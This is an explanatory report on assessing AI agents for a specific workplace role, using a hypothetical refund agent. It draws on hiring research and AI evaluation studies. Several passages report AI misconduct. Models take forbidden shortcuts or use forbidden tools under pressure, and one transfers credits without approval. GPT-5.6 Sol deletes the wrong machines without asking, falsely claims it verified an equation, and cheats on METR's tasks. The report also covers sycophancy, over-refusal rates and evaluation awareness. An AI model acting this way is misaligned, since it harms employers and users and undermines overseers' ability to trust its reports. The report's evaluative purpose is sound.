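# Assessing an AI system for a specific role before deployment

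## What it means to assess an AI system for a role

Assessing an AI system for a role means finding out, before it starts work, whether it can do a particular job and how it tends to behave while doing it. Organisations now use AI systems for work that staff used to do, such as answering customers, checking invoices and writing software. Many of these systems look up records, send messages and move money, so misjudging them can do more harm than a wrong answer on a screen. The assessor judges whether a specific system, as it is set up, is fit for a specific role. A role is the set of tasks, permissions, users and supervision that a system has in one workplace. Raising the spending limit or adding a new group of customers therefore changes the role, even if the software stays the same.

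A hypothetical retailer wants an AI refund agent to handle the 10,000 refund requests it receives each month. The agent may refund up to $200 without approval, must pass larger refunds to a member of staff, and has access to customer records. These facts determine much of what an assessor has to examine. With 10,000 requests a month, an error that occurs once in a thousand requests will occur about ten times a month. The $200 limit caps the loss from one mistaken refund, but not the total loss from a repeated mistake. Access to customer records adds the risk that the agent will disclose someone's personal details, a harm unrelated to the size of the refund.

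### The model and the system

A model is the trained network without added instructions, tools or memory. A system is a model together with the instructions, tools, memory and interface it has in deployment. Engineers call the software layer around the model a scaffold or a harness. It controls what text reaches the model, which actions the model can take and how much of the earlier work stays in the model's input. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI agents, describes an agent as a model, a harness and an environment, and treats safety as a property of the combination.

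The test closest to the retailer's case comes from banking. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) ran four models through five harnesses, with 156 cases for each pairing, and counted how many cases each pairing handled in line with banking conduct rules. Averaged over the models, the harnesses differed little, from 87.3% to 92.1% correct, but individual models could vary more. Qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant of the four models in a harness with a reviewer, with 93.6% of cases correct, and the least compliant in one where it could reach the bank's policy only by searching for it, with 82.1%. The choice of harness made no detectable difference for DeepSeek-v4.1-flash. The test of whether harness effects differ between models fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), and the paper calls the evidence suggestive. Even so, a gap of 11.5 points is large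 for an employer. If the banking rates carried over to refunds, which we can't know from this study, the retailer would have 1,150 more mishandled requests a month.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), safety scores barely changed under two common harness designs, one in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting and one in which several copies of a model work together. A "map-reduce" design, which cuts the material into pieces and merges the partial results, lowered safety overall, but its effect on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, differed in direction between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on the same items on which Meta's Llama 4 gained 18.8. An assessor therefore cannot account for the harness by subtracting a standard amount from a model's published score.

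The ranking of models can also change with the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly models rank under different scaffolds. On a scale where values near 1 mean close agreement, it found 0.852 for one benchmark and 0.151 for another, though the lower figure has a wide margin of error. The paper recommends testing with several scaffolds to learn about a model in general. A buyer who will deploy one particular combination of model and scaffold, as the retailer will, can treat the scaffold as part of the system being tested.

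The same model could run the refund agent in two different set-ups. In the first, the payment tool rejects any refund that would take an order past $200 in total, the refund policy is included in the instructions for every request, the agent can open only the record of the customer who is writing, and staff accept larger cases at any hour. In the second, the $200 limit appears only in the instructions, the agent has to search for the policy, it can open every customer's record, and staff take over cases only in office hours. Late on a Saturday, a customer asks for $350. In the first set-up, the agent can pass the case on or do nothing. In the second, it can also pay the $350, or pay $175 twice and stay under the limit each time. A model with even a slight tendency to finish the task by any available means might be fit for the job in the first set-up and unfit in the second. This dependence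 on the set-up is one reason why Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that tests of a model cannot by themselves settle claims about its deployment.

### Dispositions, capabilities and propensities

The retailer mostly wants to know what the system would do in situations that have not happened yet. Philosophers call a tendency to behave in a certain way under stated conditions a disposition, whether or not those conditions have occurred. The usual example is a wine glass, which is fragile even while it stands whole on the shelf, because it would break if something struck it hard enough. Its fragility is a fact about the glass, though nobody can see it the way they see the colour of an apple.

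*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI and adds a complication. A glass inside a protective box is as fragile as before, but the glass and box together withstand more, so a tester has to say whether a result describes the glass alone or the two together. Like the box, the payment tool that rejects refunds above $200 changes what the system will do without changing the model. If a later update removes the check, the old weakness is exposed again.

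Two kinds of disposition matter for a role. A capability is a disposition to succeed that varies with how demanding the task is. The refund agent may calculate the right refund for a single returned shirt but fail on an order with a discount code, a partial return and a gift card. A propensity, or tendency, is a disposition to act in a certain way that varies with incentives and cues. How often the agent pays a doubtful claim may depend on whether the customer is angry or whether the hand-over queue is closed. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, informally describe the difference as what a system can do versus what it tends to do. Their battery covers 28 propensities, including risk aversion, conscientiousness and the habit of answering without the necessary information, but only a few will be relevant to a given role.

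More capability helps the work, or at least doesn't harm it, but a system can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) bases its measurement method on this. Each task has a band of suitable values, and a system fails if its tendency lies above or below that band. A refund agent that trusts every story pays out to fraudsters, while one that suspects everybody turns away honest customers or passes so many of the 10,000 requests to staff that it saves no work. The same paper describes a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about age or gender. It finds the best allocation when age and gender play no part, but otherwise the bias spoils the result.

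The clearest evidence of how far conduct varies independently of ability comes from tests in which nearly every model could do the work. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. When the official procedure was available, the models completed 98.9% of the tasks. Across all runs, a quarter of which permitted the shortcut, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash took it 17.3% of the time. Differences in ability can hardly explain this spread, because so few runs failed. Conduct also varied with circumstances. Blocking the official procedure raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37 in 210 runs, but telling the models that the stakes were critical had no effect.

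One of the seven tasks is much like the refund desk. The agent had to keep a budget shortfall from slowing a cloud service, and it could take credits from another team without the required finance approval. When the official route was blocked, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits and said finance would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Someone counting only finished tasks would prefer GLM-5.1, but a retailer with a $200 limit should prefer GPT-5.5. The experiment was small, with three runs of each model in each condition, and its authors warn against reading the rates as estimates of deployment risk.

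*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, supports the same conclusion with much harsher methods. It found a correlation of about 0.10, close to none, between models' general capability, as measured by a public leaderboard, and how often they used a forbidden tool under pressure. When asked directly, the models acknowledged in more than 99% of cases that the tool was off limits, but under pressure they used it in 46.9% of scenarios on average. These were 2025 models, and the permitted tool returned an error every time while increasingly urgent messages demanded a result, so we can infer little from that rate about an ordinary day at a refund desk. The results are still a reason to watch whether an agent follows a rule in practice, since it can describe the rule correctly and still break it.

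Some evidence suggests that knowing a system's tendencies improves forecasts of its success, though so far the gain is small. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted which test questions a model would get right, first from the abilities each question demanded and then with tendencies added. Adding tendencies raised accuracy by 0.019, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, for benchmarks the predictor had not seen, but made no reliable difference for familiar ones. The study used written questions, and the researchers expect tendencies to matter more in long tasks and in dealings with people, which they left for later work.

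### Who judges, and what each party decides

The developer is the company that trained the model or built the system. It decides whether a product is ready for release, and for which uses. A refund agent may well have two developers, the laboratory that trained the model and the software firm that built the agent around it. Perhaps neither has seen the retailer's refund policy or staff rota.

The manager is the person in the deploying organisation who decides whether the system gets the role. The manager also has a say in what the role includes, so they can approve the system with limits, such as "yes, up to $50" or "yes, but without the customer database".

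A specialist assessor is a person or body trained in testing AI systems or in the occupation concerned, who did not build the system and will not manage it. For the refund agent, this could be a testing firm or someone who ran a refund department elsewhere. The assessor decides which tests bear on the role and what conclusions the results support, and reports to the manager. Suppose the assessor estimates that the agent wrongly pays one in 200 refund requests, or about 50 a month. Whether the retailer can accept 50 a month depends on its margins, its staff costs and how many mistakes its staff make now. The manager has an authority on those matters that the assessor lacks.

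### Benchmark scores and monitoring

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers and researchers compare many models, usually by the share of tasks that each gets right. It helps in drawing up a shortlist, but an average score doesn't show where a model fails. Voudouris and colleagues point out that a score of 62.5% on a set of competition mathematics problems doesn't show which features of a problem cause the errors. An agent could score 95% on customer service tasks and mishandle every request just above $200. The score also depends on the harness used to run the benchmark, which will seldom be the retailer's. A role assessment instead starts with one job and one set-up, and its results need not be useful to anybody else.

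Monitoring begins once the agent is at work. It covers real customers' requests, including ones no tester would have thought of, but it only records what has already happened. If nobody asked for $350 on a Saturday night during the first month, the logs don't show how the agent handles that request. Any errors they do show have already reached customers. An assessor can test the Saturday request before deployment, as often as necessary.

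During a staged test, a model may recognise that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness, and it may change the model's behaviour. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of it in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, but their search could detect it only when a model put it into words.

### Terms and steps

Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from the testing of job applicants.

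| Term | Meaning | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Structured assessment | An assessment whose tasks, scoring rules and way of combining scores are fixed before anyone sees the results | The assessor writes down in advance that a single unauthorised payment above $200 means a fail |
| Work sample | A test task from the role itself, with a score for the finished work | An old request with its order record; the score depends on the amount, the account and the note on file |
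| Reliability | How far an assessment gives the same result when the run, wording or rater changes | The same request in other words leads to the same refund |
| Validity | How far the evidence supports the conclusion that someone draws from a score | High marks for courtesy do not support a conclusion about correct amounts |
| Predictive validity | How well scores from before deployment forecast what happens in the role | Agents with fewer errors in the test also make fewer errors with customers |

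An assessment has seven steps. The retailer chooses the assessors. The assessors describe the role, test the agent's work on tasks from it, test the agent's tendencies under the role's pressures, and check that the results are reliable. The manager decides whether the agent gets the role, and on what terms. After launch, someone compares the agent's behaviour in use with what the assessment led the retailer to expect. If the developer replaces the model or an engineer rewrites the instructions, the retailer has a different system, and the earlier results may no longer hold.

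## How structured assessment compares with a manager's judgement

The manager of the refund desk could decide, without a specialist, whether to deploy the agent. The agent would answer live requests for a week while the manager watched, and staff would approve each payment before it went out. A manager knows things that an outsider would not think to test, for instance that one supplier's boots split every winter, so most complaints about them are true. The manager also answers for the losses, so they have good reason to watch carefully. The trial is also cheap, and it uses real customers and the exact set-up that the retailer will deploy.

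Many software developers already choose AI systems by their own judgement. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, found that only 27% usually kept the default model in their tool. 73% matched the model to the difficulty of the task, 59% matched it to a specific capability, and 41% used different models at different stages, such as planning and implementation. Some 38% worked without an agent when they judged that guiding and correcting it would take more effort than the task itself. These self-reports show that developers choose deliberately, but not whether they choose well. A developer who picks the wrong model can also switch the same afternoon, while the retailer is picking one system for every request.

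The manager's trial can show little about rare errors. If staff have time to check 200 requests, an error that occurs once in a thousand requests has an 82% chance of not appearing at all. Even if all 200 are handled correctly, the error rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence, which would mean 150 bad refunds a month. A specialist who drew 200 requests at random would do no better. Any advantage has to come from deliberately choosing difficult cases and scoring them by fixed rules, which a manager can also do. It therefore helps to separate who makes the judgement from how they make it, since most of the evidence is about how they make it.

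### Evidence from hiring people

Psychologists have long measured how well different ways of judging job applicants predict their later performance. They report this as a correlation, where 0 means no predictive value and 1 means perfect prediction. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale, whereas in an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an impression.

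Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-estimated these correlations in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* and concluded that the field had overrated most of its methods. A follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), lists the new figures alongside those from an influential 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. The last column below gives the value the correlation exceeds in roughly nine out of ten settings.

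| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Spread between settings (standard deviation) | Exceeded in about 9 of 10 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.01 |

None of these methods predicts job performance very well. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.42 means that the higher scorer of two applicants is the better worker about 64 times in 100. With a correlation of 0.19, it is about 56 times, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

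The revision concerns a statistical correction. A firm that hires only the top half of applicants on a test can later compare scores with performance only among the people it hired. Their scores are closer together than those of all applicants, so the correlation comes out lower. Researchers call this range restriction, and they raise the correlation to correct for it. When a firm hires the top half on the test itself, the spread of scores among those hired is 60% of the spread among all applicants, which justifies raising the correlation by 67%.

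In about 80% of the studies, however, researchers gave the test to current employees, whom the firm had hired by another method. Scores in such a group spread almost as widely as they would among applicants. Sackett and colleagues calculate that the spread is at least 90% of the applicants' spread unless the old method and the new test correlate above 0.50 or the firm hired fewer than one applicant in ten. Earlier reviewers nevertheless applied the large correction to every study. The new estimates omit the correction where there is no sound basis for estimating it.

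Some selection researchers object that this leaves the estimates too low, particularly for tests of general mental ability. Their objection hardly affects the comparison between structured and unstructured interviews, because structured interviews were ahead by 0.13 on the old figures and are ahead by 0.23 on the new ones. In some settings, unstructured interviews don't predict job performance at all, whereas work samples, though weaker predictors than people used to think, are fairly consistent across settings.

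Sackett and colleagues also observe that the methods at the top of their list are specific to a job, and that such methods tend to predict performance better than general measures of ability or personality. This partly supports the manager's approach, because a week of live requests is very close to a work sample. But the manager has no rules, written beforehand, for what counts as a good refund. Only chatting with the agent for an hour is much more like an unstructured interview.

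### Combining the scores

If the trial produces scores for correct amounts, respect for the $200 limit, protection of customer records and courtesy, somebody still has to combine them into one judgement. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared two ways of doing this for job applicants and students, using 25 samples from 17 studies. Either a formula combined the information, sometimes by averaging the scores with equal weights, or experts looked at it and formed an overall impression.

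The formulas' predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with job performance, compared with 0.28 for the experts' predictions. The formulas also did better at predicting success in training (0.31 against 0.16), advancement at work (0.42 against 0.36) and students' grades (0.58 against 0.48), but there was almost no difference for other academic outcomes such as finishing a degree (0.47 against 0.46). Kuncel and colleagues estimate that a firm hiring three applicants in ten loses about a quarter of the extra good hires its selection methods would otherwise bring if it relies on impressions.

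The experts in these studies knew the jobs and the organisations, and they often had more information about the applicant than the formula did. The result is therefore evidence against relying on a manager's local knowledge, at least when the manager adds it as a feeling at the last step. It is equally strong evidence against relying on a specialist assessor who reads a folder of test results and writes "fit for purpose" at the end.

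The likely reason is that people weigh the same facts differently each time. An expert may let past achievements count heavily for one applicant and hardly at all for the next. At the refund desk, a manager might let a charming apology outweigh two wrong amounts on Monday but give it no weight by Thursday. Earlier research fitted formulas to experts' past judgements and found that the formula forecast better than the expert it came from, because it applied the expert's usual weights every time. Studies of expert judgement have found little or no forecasting power in departures from those weights, so they don't seem to contain real insight that would justify the inconsistency.

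The direction of this finding is more certain than its size. In all nine samples on job performance, the formula's correlation was higher than the experts', but the difference ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, and the largest came from a sample of only 35 people. A formula also fits the data that produced it better than it fits new data. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest adjustment for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts did not predict either outcome better.

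Kuncel and colleagues reject the common objection that jobs change and that a person can adapt where a formula can't. They argue that the main elements of jobs have stayed remarkably stable and that formulas tolerate moderate errors in their weights. This is less reassuring for AI, since a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight. But they also point out that an expert can change the weights when circumstances change and still use the formula to combine the scores, which works for AI too. A small organisation with too few cases to work out weights from data can take them from published research or, better, from the averaged opinions of several experts.

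On this evidence, people are good at gathering information but less good at combining it. This suggests that the retailer's manager can usefully propose the test cases, including the boots, and decide beforehand how many rude replies are as bad as one wrong payment. The retailer should then calculate the result from that weighting, without letting anyone adjust it.

### What carries over to AI systems

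The finding on formulas is about the people who judge, and they seem unlikely to become more consistent when the candidate is software. The studies all dealt with workers and students, so this is an inference, but it seems fairly safe.

The correlation figures for interviews and work samples don't apply directly to AI agents. Hiring research studies how to predict which of many applicants will do best. The retailer may be considering only one agent, or three, and needs to know whether an agent makes a wrong payment once in 200 requests or once in 2,000. A method could rank agents perfectly without measuring that error rate. The scale of mistakes also differs, because one weak clerk in a team of twenty mishandles only a share of the work, while a flaw in the agent affects every request of the kind that triggers it.

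Interview questions are also less useful with an AI agent than with a human applicant. An interviewer can learn something from how an applicant once dealt with an angry customer, but the models in PropensityBench could describe a rule correctly and still break it.

In other ways, structured testing is easier with software than with people. Work samples suit few entry-level jobs because new staff learn the work after they start, but an AI refund agent arrives with its instructions and tools and can attempt real requests on the first day. The assessor can also give it the same request fifty times in different words, which a job applicant would not tolerate. Performance can be measured better too. Hiring studies commonly rely on supervisors' ratings, which are themselves managers' opinions, whereas the retailer can count the agent's wrong payments.

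Another habit from hiring may mislead a manager. People often assume that someone who can do a hard task can also do an easier one, for example that a clerk who can work out a partial refund on a discounted order can read the date on a receipt. This assumption is usually right about people, and they are likely to make it about AI too.

### Generalising from a few answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied exactly this kind of inference. They begin with the way a benchmark scores a model f. Each question x has a fixed share p(x) of the test, and t(x, f(x)) is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is

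Σ p(x) · t(x, f(x)).

In practice people decide which questions to hand over, and they decide after seeing the model at work. The fixed share p(x) gives way to h(x | f), the share of each question that people choose to give to this particular model:

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)).

The second sum can fall when a model improves. In the paper's example, one model can do arithmetic but no other mathematics, while another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. Users soon learn to give the weaker model only arithmetic, so it makes no mistakes, but they trust the stronger one with all of mathematics and it gets some of their work wrong.

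To find out how people form these beliefs, the researchers asked online respondents how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed the respondents how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 responses on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs where people did.

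BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on the responses, could predict from the text of two questions whether a respondent would revise their estimate. It scored 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing, while a prediction based only on whether the earlier answer was right scored 0.60. The predicted chance of a revision was higher after a wrong answer (0.46 on average) than after a right one (0.32).

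Vafa and colleagues next compared these expectations with the actual answers of eight models. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched expectations best for a user who accepts a better-than-even chance of a correct answer, scoring 0.569 out of 1. It also ranked first for a user who wants 90% confidence, but last for one who wants 99%, scoring 0.379 compared with 0.392 for the small model Alpaca. The researchers conclude that large models can create false confidence where mistakes are costly. In their examples, Meta's Llama-2 70B calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic sum wrong. It also kept track of the players' positions in a football puzzle but failed on a puzzle with almost the same wording.

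The reversal at high stakes is modest, with a difference of 0.013 between first and last place on 500 sampled pairs of questions, using BERT's estimates in place of people's actual beliefs. The models are also far behind those of 2026. The respondents saw a single answer from a model whose name they didn't know, while a manager would watch 200 requests and could learn from them. The individual failures are more instructive than the ranking, because in each one a success made people more confident that the model could do something it couldn't. A manager who sees the agent calm ten angry customers may start to trust it with gift cards, when it would be safer to test how it handles them.

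### Judging after real use

The manager might fairly say that a week of real work tells you more than any survey. Software developers who have used AI on their own projects are in a situation much like the manager's, because they know the work well and care how it turns out. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has tested how accurately such developers judge the help they get from AI.

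In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks on large, mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers listed their tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

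Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but AI had increased it by 19%. Weeks of practice on real tasks had barely changed their estimate, which was still 39 percentage points from the measured result.

Outside experts did worse, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%, although both groups had a detailed description of the study. Expertise in AI gave no advantage to people who were only estimating, which matters when choosing between a manager's judgement and a specialist's. The random draw and the timing of each task revealed the error.

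The sample was small, and the 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and the projects had unusually high standards. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown to other settings or to later models. METR (2025), in a post on how it communicates its results, called people's poor estimates of the speedup a much more robust lesson than the slowdown. Estimating time is also a different task from spotting errors. The minutes lost in checking and repairing AI output are easy to forget, while a manager who keeps proper records can count wrong refunds. The developers' errors are therefore a stronger reason to distrust a manager's sense that the agent "saves us hours" than to distrust the manager's count of wrong refunds.

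A follow-up that began in August 2025 casts doubt on whether the slowdown applies to current tools. In February, METR (2026) reported that ten of the original developers now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 newly recruited developers, the saving was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, but it calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half the work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. The published results include no new comparison between how much developers thought AI helped and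 the measured effect, so the evidence of misjudgement still comes from early 2025.

The problem METR had with its follow-up could easily recur at the refund desk. If staff can choose which requests go to the agent, the trial will only show how well it handles the requests they chose. Enthusiasts will send it easy ones to save time, and sceptics may send it the worst they can find. Choosing requests at random avoids both problems at no extra cost.

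More recent evidence suggests that self-reports still run high. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest value estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

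METR recommends that future surveys ask managers or productivity researchers, who might give more grounded and less biased answers than the people using the tools. This is a reasonable expectation that supports relying on a manager's judgement, but it is not yet a finding, because the survey had no productivity measurements to compare with anyone's answers.

One argument for the expectation is that a manager can see problems that a tool causes for people other than its user. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data that the firm Faros AI gathered from the software tools of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers' gains persisted into May 2026, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains. A retailer's refund agent could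 similarly reply quickly while creating more work for the finance team and the complaints line. A manager who collects figures from those departments will notice the extra work, which probably won't show in the agent's replies.

Even people who supervise an AI system closely take shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used software agents at least weekly in their work. They set limits beforehand, planned jointly with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. But they had trouble reviewing code that an agent had written, and one way they dealt with this was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The paper describes the aim as efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the findings may partly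 reflect one firm's habits. Still, these were experienced people in well-resourced organisations, and a busy refund manager who approves payments in a trial may also take shortcuts, such as checking that the amount looks right without opening the customer's file to see whether the claim was true.

### A trial that would compare them directly

None of the studies above had managers and specialist assessors judge the same AI systems for the same role. The hiring research supports structured assessment, and the developer trial shows that people experienced in the work can still misjudge AI. But the retailer can't tell from either whether a specialist is worth the fee once the manager uses fixed cases and scoring.

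An experiment could settle this by varying both who judges and how they judge. Researchers would recruit refund managers and specialist assessors. Half of each group, chosen at random, would try out each agent as they pleased and give an overall opinion. The other half would use a fixed set of cases, written scoring rules and a formula. Everyone would have the same number of hours. For each agent, participants would forecast the number of wrong payments, unauthorised payments and privacy breaches per thousand requests, and say whether they would give the agent the role.

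The agents would then work through several thousand real requests, with staff making every payment so that a bad agent would not harm customers. Graders would count the errors without knowing the forecasts or which agent did the work. The researchers would have to follow up every agent, including those that all the participants rejected. If they followed up only the approved ones, they would recreate the problem of range restriction in the hiring studies.

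The trial would need many agents. With 12, an observed correlation of 0.40 between forecasts and results would have a 95% interval from about −0.23 to 0.79, which is too wide to tell a useful method from a useless one. With 60, the interval would run from 0.16 to 0.59. The same model with different instructions or a different payment tool counts as a separate agent, which makes it easier to reach 60. But agents that share a model tend to share its faults, so the true intervals would be somewhat wider.

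If managers with fixed cases forecast as well as specialists with the same cases, the retailer could keep the assessment in-house and spend the specialists' fee on more test requests. If the specialists were still ahead, the types of error that only they foresaw would show what the retailer gets for that fee. The answer may depend on the role. A manager can count a refund desk's errors within days, so the researchers should repeat the trial on work where mistakes take months to surface, such as drafting contracts.

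## How outside specialists' assessments compare with the developer's own

The software firm that sells the refund agent and the laboratory that trained its underlying model have both tested it already, and are willing to show the retailer their results. A specialist assessor would charge to repeat part of that work, with less time and less knowledge of the product. The fee makes sense only if outsiders find things that developers miss or leave out. In a few cases from 2025 and 2026, developers and outsiders examined the same model, so we can compare their reports.

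### The developer's case

A developer can fairly claim that nobody is better placed to test its model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the company's tests of a family of three new models, of which Sol is the most capable. Before release, OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with Sol in place of the older model to forecast how Sol would behave. It also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for prompts that would defeat its safeguards. Outside testers don't have those conversations, and few could pay for that much computing.

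OpenAI's staff had also been using Sol for their own work while an automated monitor looked for misconduct. One user authorised it to delete three remote machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking, and later admitted that unsaved work on one of them might be gone. In another case it wrote in a research draft that it had verified an equation, although it knew it had not. An assessor with a fixed set of tasks might never have created these situations. The refund agent's vendor may have thousands of similar records from other shops.

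Developers know how to run their models properly, and they can fix a fault and repeat the test the same day. They can also argue that testing in-house is more secure, because each outsider given access to a model without its safeguards is another person who could leak it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says outside assessments complement a developer's own tests but cannot replace them. It adds that few organisations can do such assessments well, and that few people have both skill in testing AI and knowledge of a field such as biology.

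Developers also report unfavorable findings. OpenAI wrote in the card that Sol goes beyond the user's intentions more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely, and advised people who give Sol long coding jobs to supervise the work.

A developer still has an interest in release, because it loses money each week that a product waits. It also chooses the tests, decides which failures count as minor and writes the summary. Its staff can make every one of these choices honestly and still favor release each time. The retailer couldn't tell from the vendor's report alone whether this had happened.

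### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own internal tests on each other's public models. The testers were outsiders but hardly neutral, since each company was assessing a rival. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported Anthropic's findings on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. OpenAI (2025) reported on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both teams used the API available to any paying developer, and each company relaxed some of its external filters so that the other could see how the model itself behaved. Anthropic could not run its tests that require access to a model's private reasoning.

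Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be as well behaved as its own models or better, but found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped too readily with harmful requests and that every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree. OpenAI replied that these weaknesses generally matched what it was already working on. Its researchers therefore learned little that was new, while customers, who had never seen OpenAI's internal research, learned more. OpenAI did value the tests in areas it had not given priority, such as whistleblowing.

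The two reports measured different kinds of refusal, so they seem to disagree about which company's models refuse too much. At Anthropic, Bowman and colleagues put the models in extreme scenarios and found needless refusals in about 4% of o3's conversations and less than 1% of Claude Sonnet 4's. OpenAI asked factual questions and did not let the models look anything up. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of these questions, while o3 answered far more of them and made more errors. A buyer who read only one company's report would think the other company's model was over-cautious. A retailer assessing a refund agent would want separate figures for how often it declines to state a policy it isn't sure of and how often it declines a valid refund.

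The exchange also supports the developers' claim that outsiders run unfamiliar models badly. Anthropic did much of its testing in a text-only harness that it had built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6% of all transcripts, which Bowman and colleagues blame on their own harness. In a test of covert sabotage, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but the researchers attribute most of the gap to software that discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. OpenAI used an automatic grader that made errors, and after allowing for them, it found that Claude matched o3 in one test of resistance to manipulation.

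A developer's own tests can also favour a rival's model. To test whether users could override a model's instructions, OpenAI reused prompts that human testers had found by attacking OpenAI's own models. Claude slightly outperformed o3, but the prompts had not been aimed at Claude's weak points. Both OpenAI and Anthropic warned readers against exact comparisons.

### Outside tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave METR access to both the final model and a version without guardrails, along with the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk and provided a guide to setting up the harness, which should have helped METR avoid the trouble Anthropic had with OpenAI's models a year earlier.

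METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds in half its attempts, but Sol cheated too often for the measurement to work. It exploited faults in the test environment or used strategies the task forbade, and METR detected this more often than in any public model it had tested on the same harness. METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Scoring it as success raised the estimate above 270 hours. Leaving those runs out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

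In its system card, OpenAI reports the unusually frequent cheating and METR's distrust of the result, but leaves out the three estimates. It also suggests a fairly flattering explanation, that Sol follows instructions better and has learned to persist. METR says the wording of prompts and tasks may have had an influence, but it also lists concealing misbehaviour among the model's undesirable tendencies. Persistence may well be the right explanation, but if it leads an agent to pay out $350, the retailer still loses the money.

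METR and OpenAI agreed that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but METR endorsed a weaker claim than OpenAI made. OpenAI's safety framework sets a "High" threshold for a model's ability to improve AI, and a "Critical" threshold above it. OpenAI says Sol is below High, while METR says only that it is below Critical and bases this partly on test scores OpenAI supplied.

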